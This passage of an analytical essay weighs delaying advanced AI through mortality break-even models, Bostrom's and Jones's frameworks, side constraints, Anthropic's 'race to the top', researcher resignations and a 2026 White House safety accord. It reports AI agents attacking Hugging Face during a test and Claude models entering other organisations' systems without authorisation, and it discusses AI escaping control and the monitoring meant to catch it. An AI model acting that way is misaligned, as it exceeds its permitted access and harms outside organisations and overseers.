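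Carlsmith replies more persuasively that if humanity can survive some realistic situations only by holding AI back, someone who rules out restraint has no plan for those situations. Resilience helps with harms society can recover from, such as a wave of cyberattacks, but it would do little against AI systems that had already taken control. Slow adoption by hospitals and businesses doesn't help with that danger either, because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face.

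The two positions are fairly close. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can give institutions valuable time to reform. Their point about obstacles also suggests that a slowdown would do less harm, because patients may lose less from AI arriving later if cures would be held up in trials for years anyway. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an unrecoverable disaster is likely enough to plan for.

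### A break-even calculation

The benefits and costs of delay can be compared by counting deaths. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, according to Our World in Data (2023). If about 62 million of them die each year, the annual death rate is roughly 0.75%. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives a UN projection of 63.6 million deaths for 2026, which barely changes the rate.

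Suppose that advanced AI built today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise it will prevent nearly all deaths from then on. A typical person alive now has a 90% chance of reaching that safer future. If developers wait a year, the person must first survive the year, which has a probability of 99.25%, and then survive the arrival of AI. Waiting is better for people now alive if:

0.9925 × (1 − new risk) > 0.90

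The new risk therefore has to be below about 9.3%. A year's delay must remove about 0.7 percentage points of risk, a little less than Carlsmith's round figure of one point.

To be worth it, a year's delay must cut the risk by roughly the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that AI goes well. If the risk starts at 50%, the delay must cut it by only about 0.4 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of the risk. If it starts at 2%, the delay must cut it by about 0.75 points, or more than a third of the risk. So people very worried about AI can favour delay even if they expect little from a year of safety research, while people only slightly worried need to expect a great deal from it.

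The example makes the benefits of AI very large and immediate. It also counts every death equally, whatever the person's age, and leaves out future generations and other dangers during the wait. The table changes some of these assumptions one at a time. In the third row, people whom AI saves live 10 more years on average, while the average person loses 40 years in a catastrophe.

| Assumption | A year's delay pays if it cuts a 10% risk to below |
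|---|---|
| AI prevents nearly all deaths | 9.3% |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 9.7% |
| AI prevents nearly all deaths, but adds only 10 years to each life | 9.8% |
| Future people together count nine times as much as everyone now alive | 9.9% |

Delay is easier to justify if the benefits are smaller, because people lose less by waiting. It is also easier to justify if future generations count, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but very little from a year's delay. The required cut in the last row is only about 0.07 points, but at that level Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe starts to matter too.

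A second year of delay may achieve less than the first. Suppose the first year lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, and the second lowers it from 9% to 8.5%. On the original assumptions, the first year is worth it but the second isn't, because it would have to bring the risk below 8.3%. A person's chance of reaching the safer future is 90% with no delay, 90.3% with a one-year delay and 90.1% with a two-year delay. So a two-year pause can be better than no pause but worse than a one-year pause. If each further year halves the previous year's gain, someone who weighs future people as in the table would wait four years.

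The same calculation works for very short delays. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later models' capabilities. If that put off all of AI's benefits by 14 days, about 2.4 million people would die in the meantime, but the delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 10% risk by even 0.03 percentage points. Häggström objects that two weeks is far too short. This low threshold doesn't answer his objection, because such a short delay may achieve almost nothing.

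The starting risk can change too, because it depends on how people build and govern AI. For this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a set chance of disaster.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped bring the dangers of AI to wide attention, focuses on the interests of people now alive in a 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without superintelligence.

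He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have 40 years left to live on average. If AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit applies only if people can never have a safer launch later, so it should not be read as the risk they should accept in general.

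Bostrom then lets them wait. His model has four inputs: p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Expected remaining years of life are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years that people live before launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until launch by the chance that it goes well and by the long life that follows. The best time to launch is when E(t) is highest:

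t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of his results are:

| Fall in the risk each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

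These percentages are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The longest delays come when safety work moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little when the work is very slow and needn't last long when it is very fast.

Bostrom's results depend heavily on his assumption that 2.5% of people die each year at every age, which he uses to get an average of 40 remaining years. In reality about 0.75% die each year, because most people now alive are still far from old age. His model therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate in his formula changes the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the correction still makes the case for waiting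 years rather than months much stronger.

The best length of delay also depends on how much people value the future and how good life after AI would be. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the distant centuries that AI might add count for less, so there is less reason to hurry. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 1% a year, this discounting changes the best choice from no delay to a 29-year wait. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best choice is again no delay.

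In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can study that system directly, and then slows as the easiest problems are solved. This favours moving quickly towards that capability and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance.

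That advice goes against Amodei's call to start slowing now. It also assumes that the danger comes mainly at launch and that someone can stop just before then. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so development before launch may be dangerous too.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. One reader of the online version objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

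### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones asks how much risk people should accept in order to become richer. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g but carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should keep using AI until:

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States it is about six, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so v(c) rises.

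With growth of 10% and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, which is above the threshold of six, so society should start using AI. When it should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones calls γ. If γ is 1, society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only five and society shouldn't start.

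His second model has a single risk, taken at the moment of adoption, and AI can also make people live longer. Society should adopt AI if the risk is below a cutoff:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, the cutoff is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because money can improve a life only so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff at 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives make up for a risk of death in a way that greater wealth cannot.

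In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff when AI only makes people richer, since extinction would destroy more of what matters. When AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff can rise above 90%, because a vast number of future people would live longer too. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which counting future people favours delay, because Jones's choice is between adopting AI now and never having it. If people can adopt it later, future generations get most of the benefit anyway.

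Jones acknowledges that safety work could make delay the better choice. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses for safety work. The original results showed no worthwhile pauses, but a correction in 2025 showed that some were worthwhile.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. It suggests that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, because they may not live to benefit from AI if it is delayed, whereas humanity can wait.

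### Disagreements about facts and about values

The most important factual disagreement is over how much a year of delay would reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that AI systems will solve the safety problems in a year or two. Amodei seems to expect much more from a short slowdown. Better evidence about safety research could in principle settle this. Evidence could also, in principle, settle how many deaths AI would prevent, how soon cures would reach patients and how large an overhang would be.

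Evidence can't settle whether people who don't yet exist should count as much as people now alive, or whether a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones treats the last two as equal because each person's chance of dying is the same, but he recognises that many think extinction is worse. People alive today also have conflicting interests. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off favours less delay.

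Some inputs are partly empirical and partly moral. Economists can estimate from people's behaviour how much they discount the future or how fast extra wealth loses its value to them, but whether a government should use those estimates when everyone's survival is at stake is a moral question.

Governments can act without first settling how much future generations count. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on concern for future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk is justified even if future generations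 count for nothing. These findings support funding safety work, but not necessarily delaying AI.

In the break-even calculation, a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.07 to 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on the choice of values. At either end of that range, people should favour the delay if they expect it to lower a 10% risk to 8%, and oppose it if they expect it to achieve almost nothing. Only people whose estimates fall within the range need to settle the moral question to decide.

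## Whether it is wrong to build a dangerous technology that others will build anyway

Most people think some acts are wrong even when the benefits outweigh the harm. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, although four more people would survive. If gambling with everyone's life is wrong in the same way, an AI company can't justify it by pointing to the cures it expects, or to a rival that would be more reckless. The break-even calculation doesn't account for this, because it only weighs the risk from AI against the benefits.

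### Side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint restricts what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Nozick used the example of a mob that will go on killing unless someone punishes a man for a crime he didn't commit. An official who wants as few people wronged as possible will punish him, but one who accepts a side constraint against punishing the innocent won't, even though the mob will then wrong more people.

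Someone can also treat harm to the innocent as one consideration among several. They may give it great weight and still allow it to be outweighed when enough lives are at stake. On this view, an AI company should ask whether its work raises or lowers the total risk in the world. A side constraint against gambling with other people's lives would forbid the company from taking such a gamble even to stop a rival from taking a bigger one.

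Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may be broken when keeping them would lead to catastrophe. Many philosophers who believe in constraints think they may be broken if enough is at stake. In the case of AI, the size of the possible disaster makes risking everyone's life seem especially wrong, but it might also excuse a company that took a smaller risk to prevent a larger one.

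### Risking lives without consent

Critics of frontier AI companies argue that if the companies' own leaders see a real chance that AI will kill everyone, building it wrongs the roughly eight billion people who never accepted that risk. A drunk driver who speeds past a school similarly wrongs the children even if he hits nobody, because he exposes them to a serious chance of death that neither they nor their parents agreed to.

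The obvious objection is that if everyone could veto every risk to themselves, nobody could do much at all. Driving and flying would be forbidden, because even sober drivers endanger pedestrians and aeroplanes occasionally crash onto people on the ground. Nozick recognised this problem and found no clear point at which a small chance of harming someone begins to violate their rights.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who works on risk, argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition. Most people endangered by cars also travel in them, or at least depend on ambulances and deliveries. The same speed limits apply to everyone, and drivers need licences and usually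 insurance.

Frontier AI might pass the test of shared benefit if it cures diseases and reduces poverty, as Amodei expects. It is less clear that the terms are fair, because people in every country share the risk, while a few companies decide how much risk to take and their shareholders receive much of the profit. A company could improve the terms by giving away some of its wealth, but it would still decide how much risk to take.

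The size of the harm matters as well. The World Health Organization estimates that road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000. Over 70 years that comes to about 1%, not far below the 2% at the low end of the estimates for AI that Soares cited. The risk to each individual may therefore not be what sets AI apart from driving. But the world has more than a billion vehicles, so the average one accounts for roughly a thousandth of a death a year. A company that takes a 2% chance of killing everyone accounts for about 160 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Road accidents also leave survivors, who can compensate the bereaved and build safer roads.

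These replies allow driving but don't allow a company to take a serious chance of human extinction. They could still allow frontier AI if the risk were small enough. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected toll would be about eight deaths, and few people would call imposing that risk intolerable. The argument from consent therefore still depends on the disputed estimates of danger.

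Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery raises another difficulty. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is the patient's best chance, but nobody can accept or refuse superintelligence for themselves alone. A woman dying of cancer might want to take the risk, and could complain that she will die because of a slowdown she did not consent to. Defenders of side constraints usually answer that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. That seems a good answer for a company that declines to build a dangerous system. It is less convincing for a government that forbids others to build one, because the government is actively blocking a possible cure.

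### "Someone worse will do it"

In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams published a case that closely resembles the position of a worried AI researcher. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him one in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and the other likely candidate has no scruples and would pursue it with more zeal. If George accepts, his family will be better off and the weapons will probably arrive later.

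A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, has to tell George to take the job. Williams doubted this. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, rather than for what we fail to stop others from doing. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. Williams thought it an attack on George's integrity to expect him to give that up whenever other people's plans change which act has the best consequences. The case doesn't prove that George must refuse, but it suggests that "someone worse will do it" leaves out something important about him.

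Politicians use a similar defence for selling weapons. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then British prime minister, as saying in 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, someone else would supply the arms. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument, according to which selling arms to an oppressive regime is permissible because its victims are no worse off than they would be without the sale. Christensen argues that it will often fail to justify such sales.

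Jonathan Glover discussed this defence in a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist agrees that the country would be better off not developing chemical weapons, but works on them because someone else would if he didn't. Glover notes that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could offer the same excuse. Few people would take it seriously from them, yet it is hard to fault if only consequences matter. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover defends the consequentialist view. He accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thinks people are often mistaken about whether their acts make a difference.

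One mistake is to ignore harms that are too small to notice. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The bandits then begin to worry that this is wrong, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every villager's plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, though the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to every villager, which adds up to one lunch.

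The same reasoning applies to a large AI company. Suppose its 5,000 employees together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Although extinction is all or nothing, each employee can add a little to its probability, and an equal share would be about 16,000 expected deaths. An engineer therefore can't justify the work by saying that one person's contribution hardly matters. The engineer could still argue that someone equally good would have taken the job, in which case leaving would prevent none of those deaths.

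Glover replies by looking at the side effects. The scientist could do something useful instead, while the person who would replace him might not. His colleagues may think better of weapons research because he does it. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, the constant deceit may spread to the rest of his life. These effects can also build on themselves, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it.

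Glover admits that side effects won't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by accepting the job. He also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If we describe the act fully, including the fact that someone else would step in, we get the same answer as before. If we ignore what others will really do, following the test can be disastrous. A state in a balance of terror might disarm on this reasoning, and its enemies might then destroy it.

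### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Much of the case for Anthropic resembles the argument George's colleague makes. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that its founders believed they could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. He calls the method a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would show that responsible practices were possible, publish its safety techniques, and use competition for staff and customers to make other companies adopt them.

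Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to influence rivals, but he concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

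Anthropic's position is weaker than George's in one respect, because George would fill an existing vacancy, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and added another competitor. Suppose, for example, that one careless company would otherwise build superintelligence, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful company joins, with an even chance of building it first and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies rush, and this raises each one's risk by more than a third, the world would have been safer without the careful company.

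Now suppose the careful company's example also lowers its rival's risk from 20% to 15%. The overall risk is then 12.5%, and rushing would have to raise both companies' risks by more than 60% to cancel the benefit. The moral defence of Anthropic therefore depends heavily on whether other companies copy its good practices and on how much Anthropic has sped them up.

The evidence on whether other companies follow Anthropic's example is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and three companies failed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but all gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. None of this shows how much Anthropic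 influenced the others, since OpenAI may have improved its testing for its own reasons.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin objected, among other things, to Anthropic's team designing its own chips, its $500 billion in deals for compute, and its heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and that they came before the call for pacing. His reply answers a charge of bad faith, but it does less to answer the worry that Anthropic is speeding up AI development, because a frontier company's ordinary business accelerates the field.

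Amodei also gave his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence. It included support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He thinks these far outweigh the company's mistakes. They are good evidence that Anthropic gives safety some weight, though a company can make sacrifices and still do more harm than good by taking part in AI development.

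The argument that others will build the technology anyway is a stronger defence of staying in the race than of having entered it. If Anthropic closed, its rivals could hire many of its researchers and compete for its chips, and the leading companies might lose their most cautious member. Its founders could therefore accept that starting the company was a mistake and still think they should keep it open.

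Letting companies judge this for themselves is risky. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with advanced AI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI as an alternative to both. Each group may have sincerely believed it would be safer than the others, but each added another company to the race. Glover discusses a similar danger, that people who believe they may do seemingly wrong things whenever it makes no difference will persuade themselves far too often that it makes none.

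### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They said that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while it quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

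The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes its signatories as a rare coalition. They include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny, and leaders of the campaign group PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, best known for arguing that AI should advance faster, also signed. He and PauseAI almost certainly object to Anthropic for different reasons, so the list is better evidence of widespread distrust than of agreement about what the company should do.

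The signatories end by rejecting Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", which comes close to invoking a side constraint. The strongest version of their argument is that Anthropic's leaders believe their work could kill everyone, that nobody authorised them to take that risk, and that predicting a rival would do worse doesn't excuse it. Someone who cares only about consequences can reach the same verdict by appealing to Glover's side effects. When the company with the best reputation for safety joins a race, racing looks more respectable, and investors and talented researchers find it easier to take part.

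Anthropic's best reply begins with the fact that refusing to build AI wouldn't have stopped anyone else. Anthropic can also warn about a race while taking part in it without contradicting itself, just as a country can call for disarmament and keep its weapons until others agree to disarm. If even side constraints give way to prevent catastrophe, cutting the risk of human extinction by five percentage points is surely enough to override them, since it means about 400 million fewer expected deaths. Anthropic can add that its current models don't impose a grave risk. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

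This reply depends on Anthropic being right about what its rivals would do and about its own influence on them. It also leaves the company to decide when its condition for stopping has been met. The finding about current models doesn't address the signatories' main complaint, which is about the self-improving systems that Anthropic hopes to build next.

Nate Soares, who signed the statement, suggests a more demanding standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". By that standard, a company that says competition forces it to race should be working as hard as it can to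 end the competition.

By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei has proposed laws that would limit his own company, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though no law yet requires it. But it also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Calvin complained that the draft would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. The Future of Life Institute was less forgiving in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

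### Refusing to take part

Employees face George's choice more directly than their companies do. In February 2026, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, warning that the "world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he said the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September, shortly before Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown, drew more attention. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found his departure more striking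 because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity.

City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Coxon as saying that his former colleagues understood the stakes but believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He had seen the race to the top from the inside and rejected it. Soares writes that Amodei later told an interviewer Coxon hadn't been talking mainly about Anthropic, and that Coxon denied this almost immediately.

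The direct effect of one resignation is probably small, since a company with thousands of applicants can replace almost anyone. In Coxon's case the side effects were much larger. Glover remarks that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, while most people attract little attention. Coxon wasn't famous, but the timing and his first-hand experience gave him an audience. It's less clear whether he changed any decisions. Amodei attributed his change of mind to the acceleration of AI and the attack on Hugging Face, so the fact that the call for a slowdown came after the resignation isn't good evidence that the resignation caused it.

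Resigning also has a drawback that George's colleague would recognise. If the people most worried about safety leave, those who remain will on average worry less, and nobody with a conscience may be present when a company has to decide whether to stop. Someone who stays can report problems, argue for delay or sign a public letter, as more than a thousand employees did in July. But staying only helps if the person does these things, rather than putting them off, and has enough influence for them to matter.

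Some people avoid this calculation by refusing to do dangerous work. An article in Philosophy Now endorses refusing war research under any circumstances, partly because inventors can't control how later governments will use their work. It then raises the hard case of a nuclear scientist in a country that a much stronger nuclear power has branded a rogue state. Amodei appeals to the same fear of being defenceless when he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Strict refusal protects the scientist's integrity but may put other people at risk.

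Most AI engineers have an easier choice than George because they can usually find other well-paid work. They can't plead poverty, as he could, but they can still argue that they might do more good by staying.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV addressed responsibility for AI in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and industry. He spoke at the new encyclical's presentation ten days later.

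Leo writes that "technology is never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. So engineers can't pass all the responsibility to users, and investors and regulators share it too. His view is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will simply arrive, whoever builds it.

In discussing limits, Leo pays particular attention to war. He warns that any technology that lets people attack without seeing human faces "lowers the moral threshold of conflict". More broadly, he demands the "disarmament of AI", by which he means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition that he says is now economic and cognitive as well as military.

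That passage bears most directly on slowing down. The defence that someone worse will build AI assumes the race will continue and concerns what a decent person should do within it. Leo treats the race as a way of thinking that people could give up. If enough of them did, a slowdown would be much easier and the defence would no longer be convincing. But if only one company gives up the competitive mentality, it still has rivals and faces the same choice as before.

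The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, welcomed the encyclical but argued in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Acemoglu, 2026) that Pope Leo hadn't pressed hard enough on the most important question, which is what AI should be designed to do. He thinks companies are wrong to aim for machines that imitate people and take over their work. He would rather they built tools that help electricians diagnose faults or nurses interpret symptoms.

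Acemoglu also wanted the debate to move "beyond exhortation toward concrete choices". In *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, the version published in Arab News, he calls for antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements workers, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for people over the data that AI systems rely on. These measures would change who controls AI and what it is for, but none directly limits how fast frontier models improve. Someone who fears extinction would therefore need additional measures.

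Acemoglu thinks the pope has made such a response a little more likely. That is probably fair, since moral appeals can help build support for laws, though they seldom do much alone. In *The pope can talk but only we can walk*, Etzioni recalls publishing a Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners in 2018, which "nobody noticed". He concludes that words can't move people who refuse to act on them, not that the oath was wrong.

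## Voluntary promises by AI companies

Etzioni wrote the oath for individuals, and few people would have known if someone broke it. A large company's public promise is easier to check, because staff, customers, investors and critics can compare it with what the company does. The most prominent promise of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September.

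### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made similar promises to the White House in 2023, did not sign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title just means AI. President Trump prefers the term and ordered federal agencies to adopt it on the day of the signing.

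The text fills a single page. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
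2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

If a model gets onto the internet during a test, the company's monitoring should catch it, and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed and confirm the repair. The outside auditor should then test the repair, and both should report to the directors. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of this kind, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

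All four layers concern how carefully a company develops AI, not how fast. A company that failed an audit could keep training while it fixed the fault, and could start training a more capable model the day after it passed every audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). No government body is responsible for checking compliance. Days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).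 But the accord gives no such body any power over the companies. The auditor's findings go to the company's board and need not be published, so a company could fail badly without the public knowing.

The accord is still more open than the arrangement before it, because anyone can read it and ask a company whether it has hired an auditor. The earlier arrangement began in June 2026, when Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but told CGTN (2026) that the government also needed the power to block dangerous releases. The leading companies agreed to the finished framework in August, but the administration then decided not to publish it (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders could not find out which models it applied to.

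The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which commentators discussed in October, is almost certainly another name for the accord. Duball used this name on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, for a four-point plan that the same six companies had signed at the White House the day before.

### What Trump meant by "morally binding"

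CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison to a constitution is misleading because no court can overrule a company for breaking the accord, as courts can when officials violate a constitution.

Trump's other remarks make it clearer that he wants companies to oversee their own models and the government to pursue criminals. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. He expected people to use the models for good, and promised that the government would "nab" those who didn't.

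That division of labour does not cover the kind of incident that led to the accord. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company test, without any criminal telling them to. Duball notes that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it has the best claim to pursue a company over a false public promise.

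The phrase "morally binding" does mean something, though, because most people think that someone who makes a promise has a duty to keep it even if nobody will punish them for breaking it. The executives gave their word in public, so breaking it would be wrong as well as embarrassing. But the duty requires only what they promised, so a company that hires an undemanding auditor for a week can claim to have kept its word. It is also unclear to whom the companies owe the duty. Anyone who has received a promise can release the person who made it, so Trump could release the companies if they made the promise to him, but nobody is in a position to do so if they made it to the public.

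### How a promise can bind without law

A company that breaks a public promise may lose people's trust and some of their business. This risk gives it a reason to keep the promise only if outsiders can find out about a breach and the promise is clear enough for them to recognise one. The risk is also smaller when every company breaks the same promise, because none looks worse than the others.

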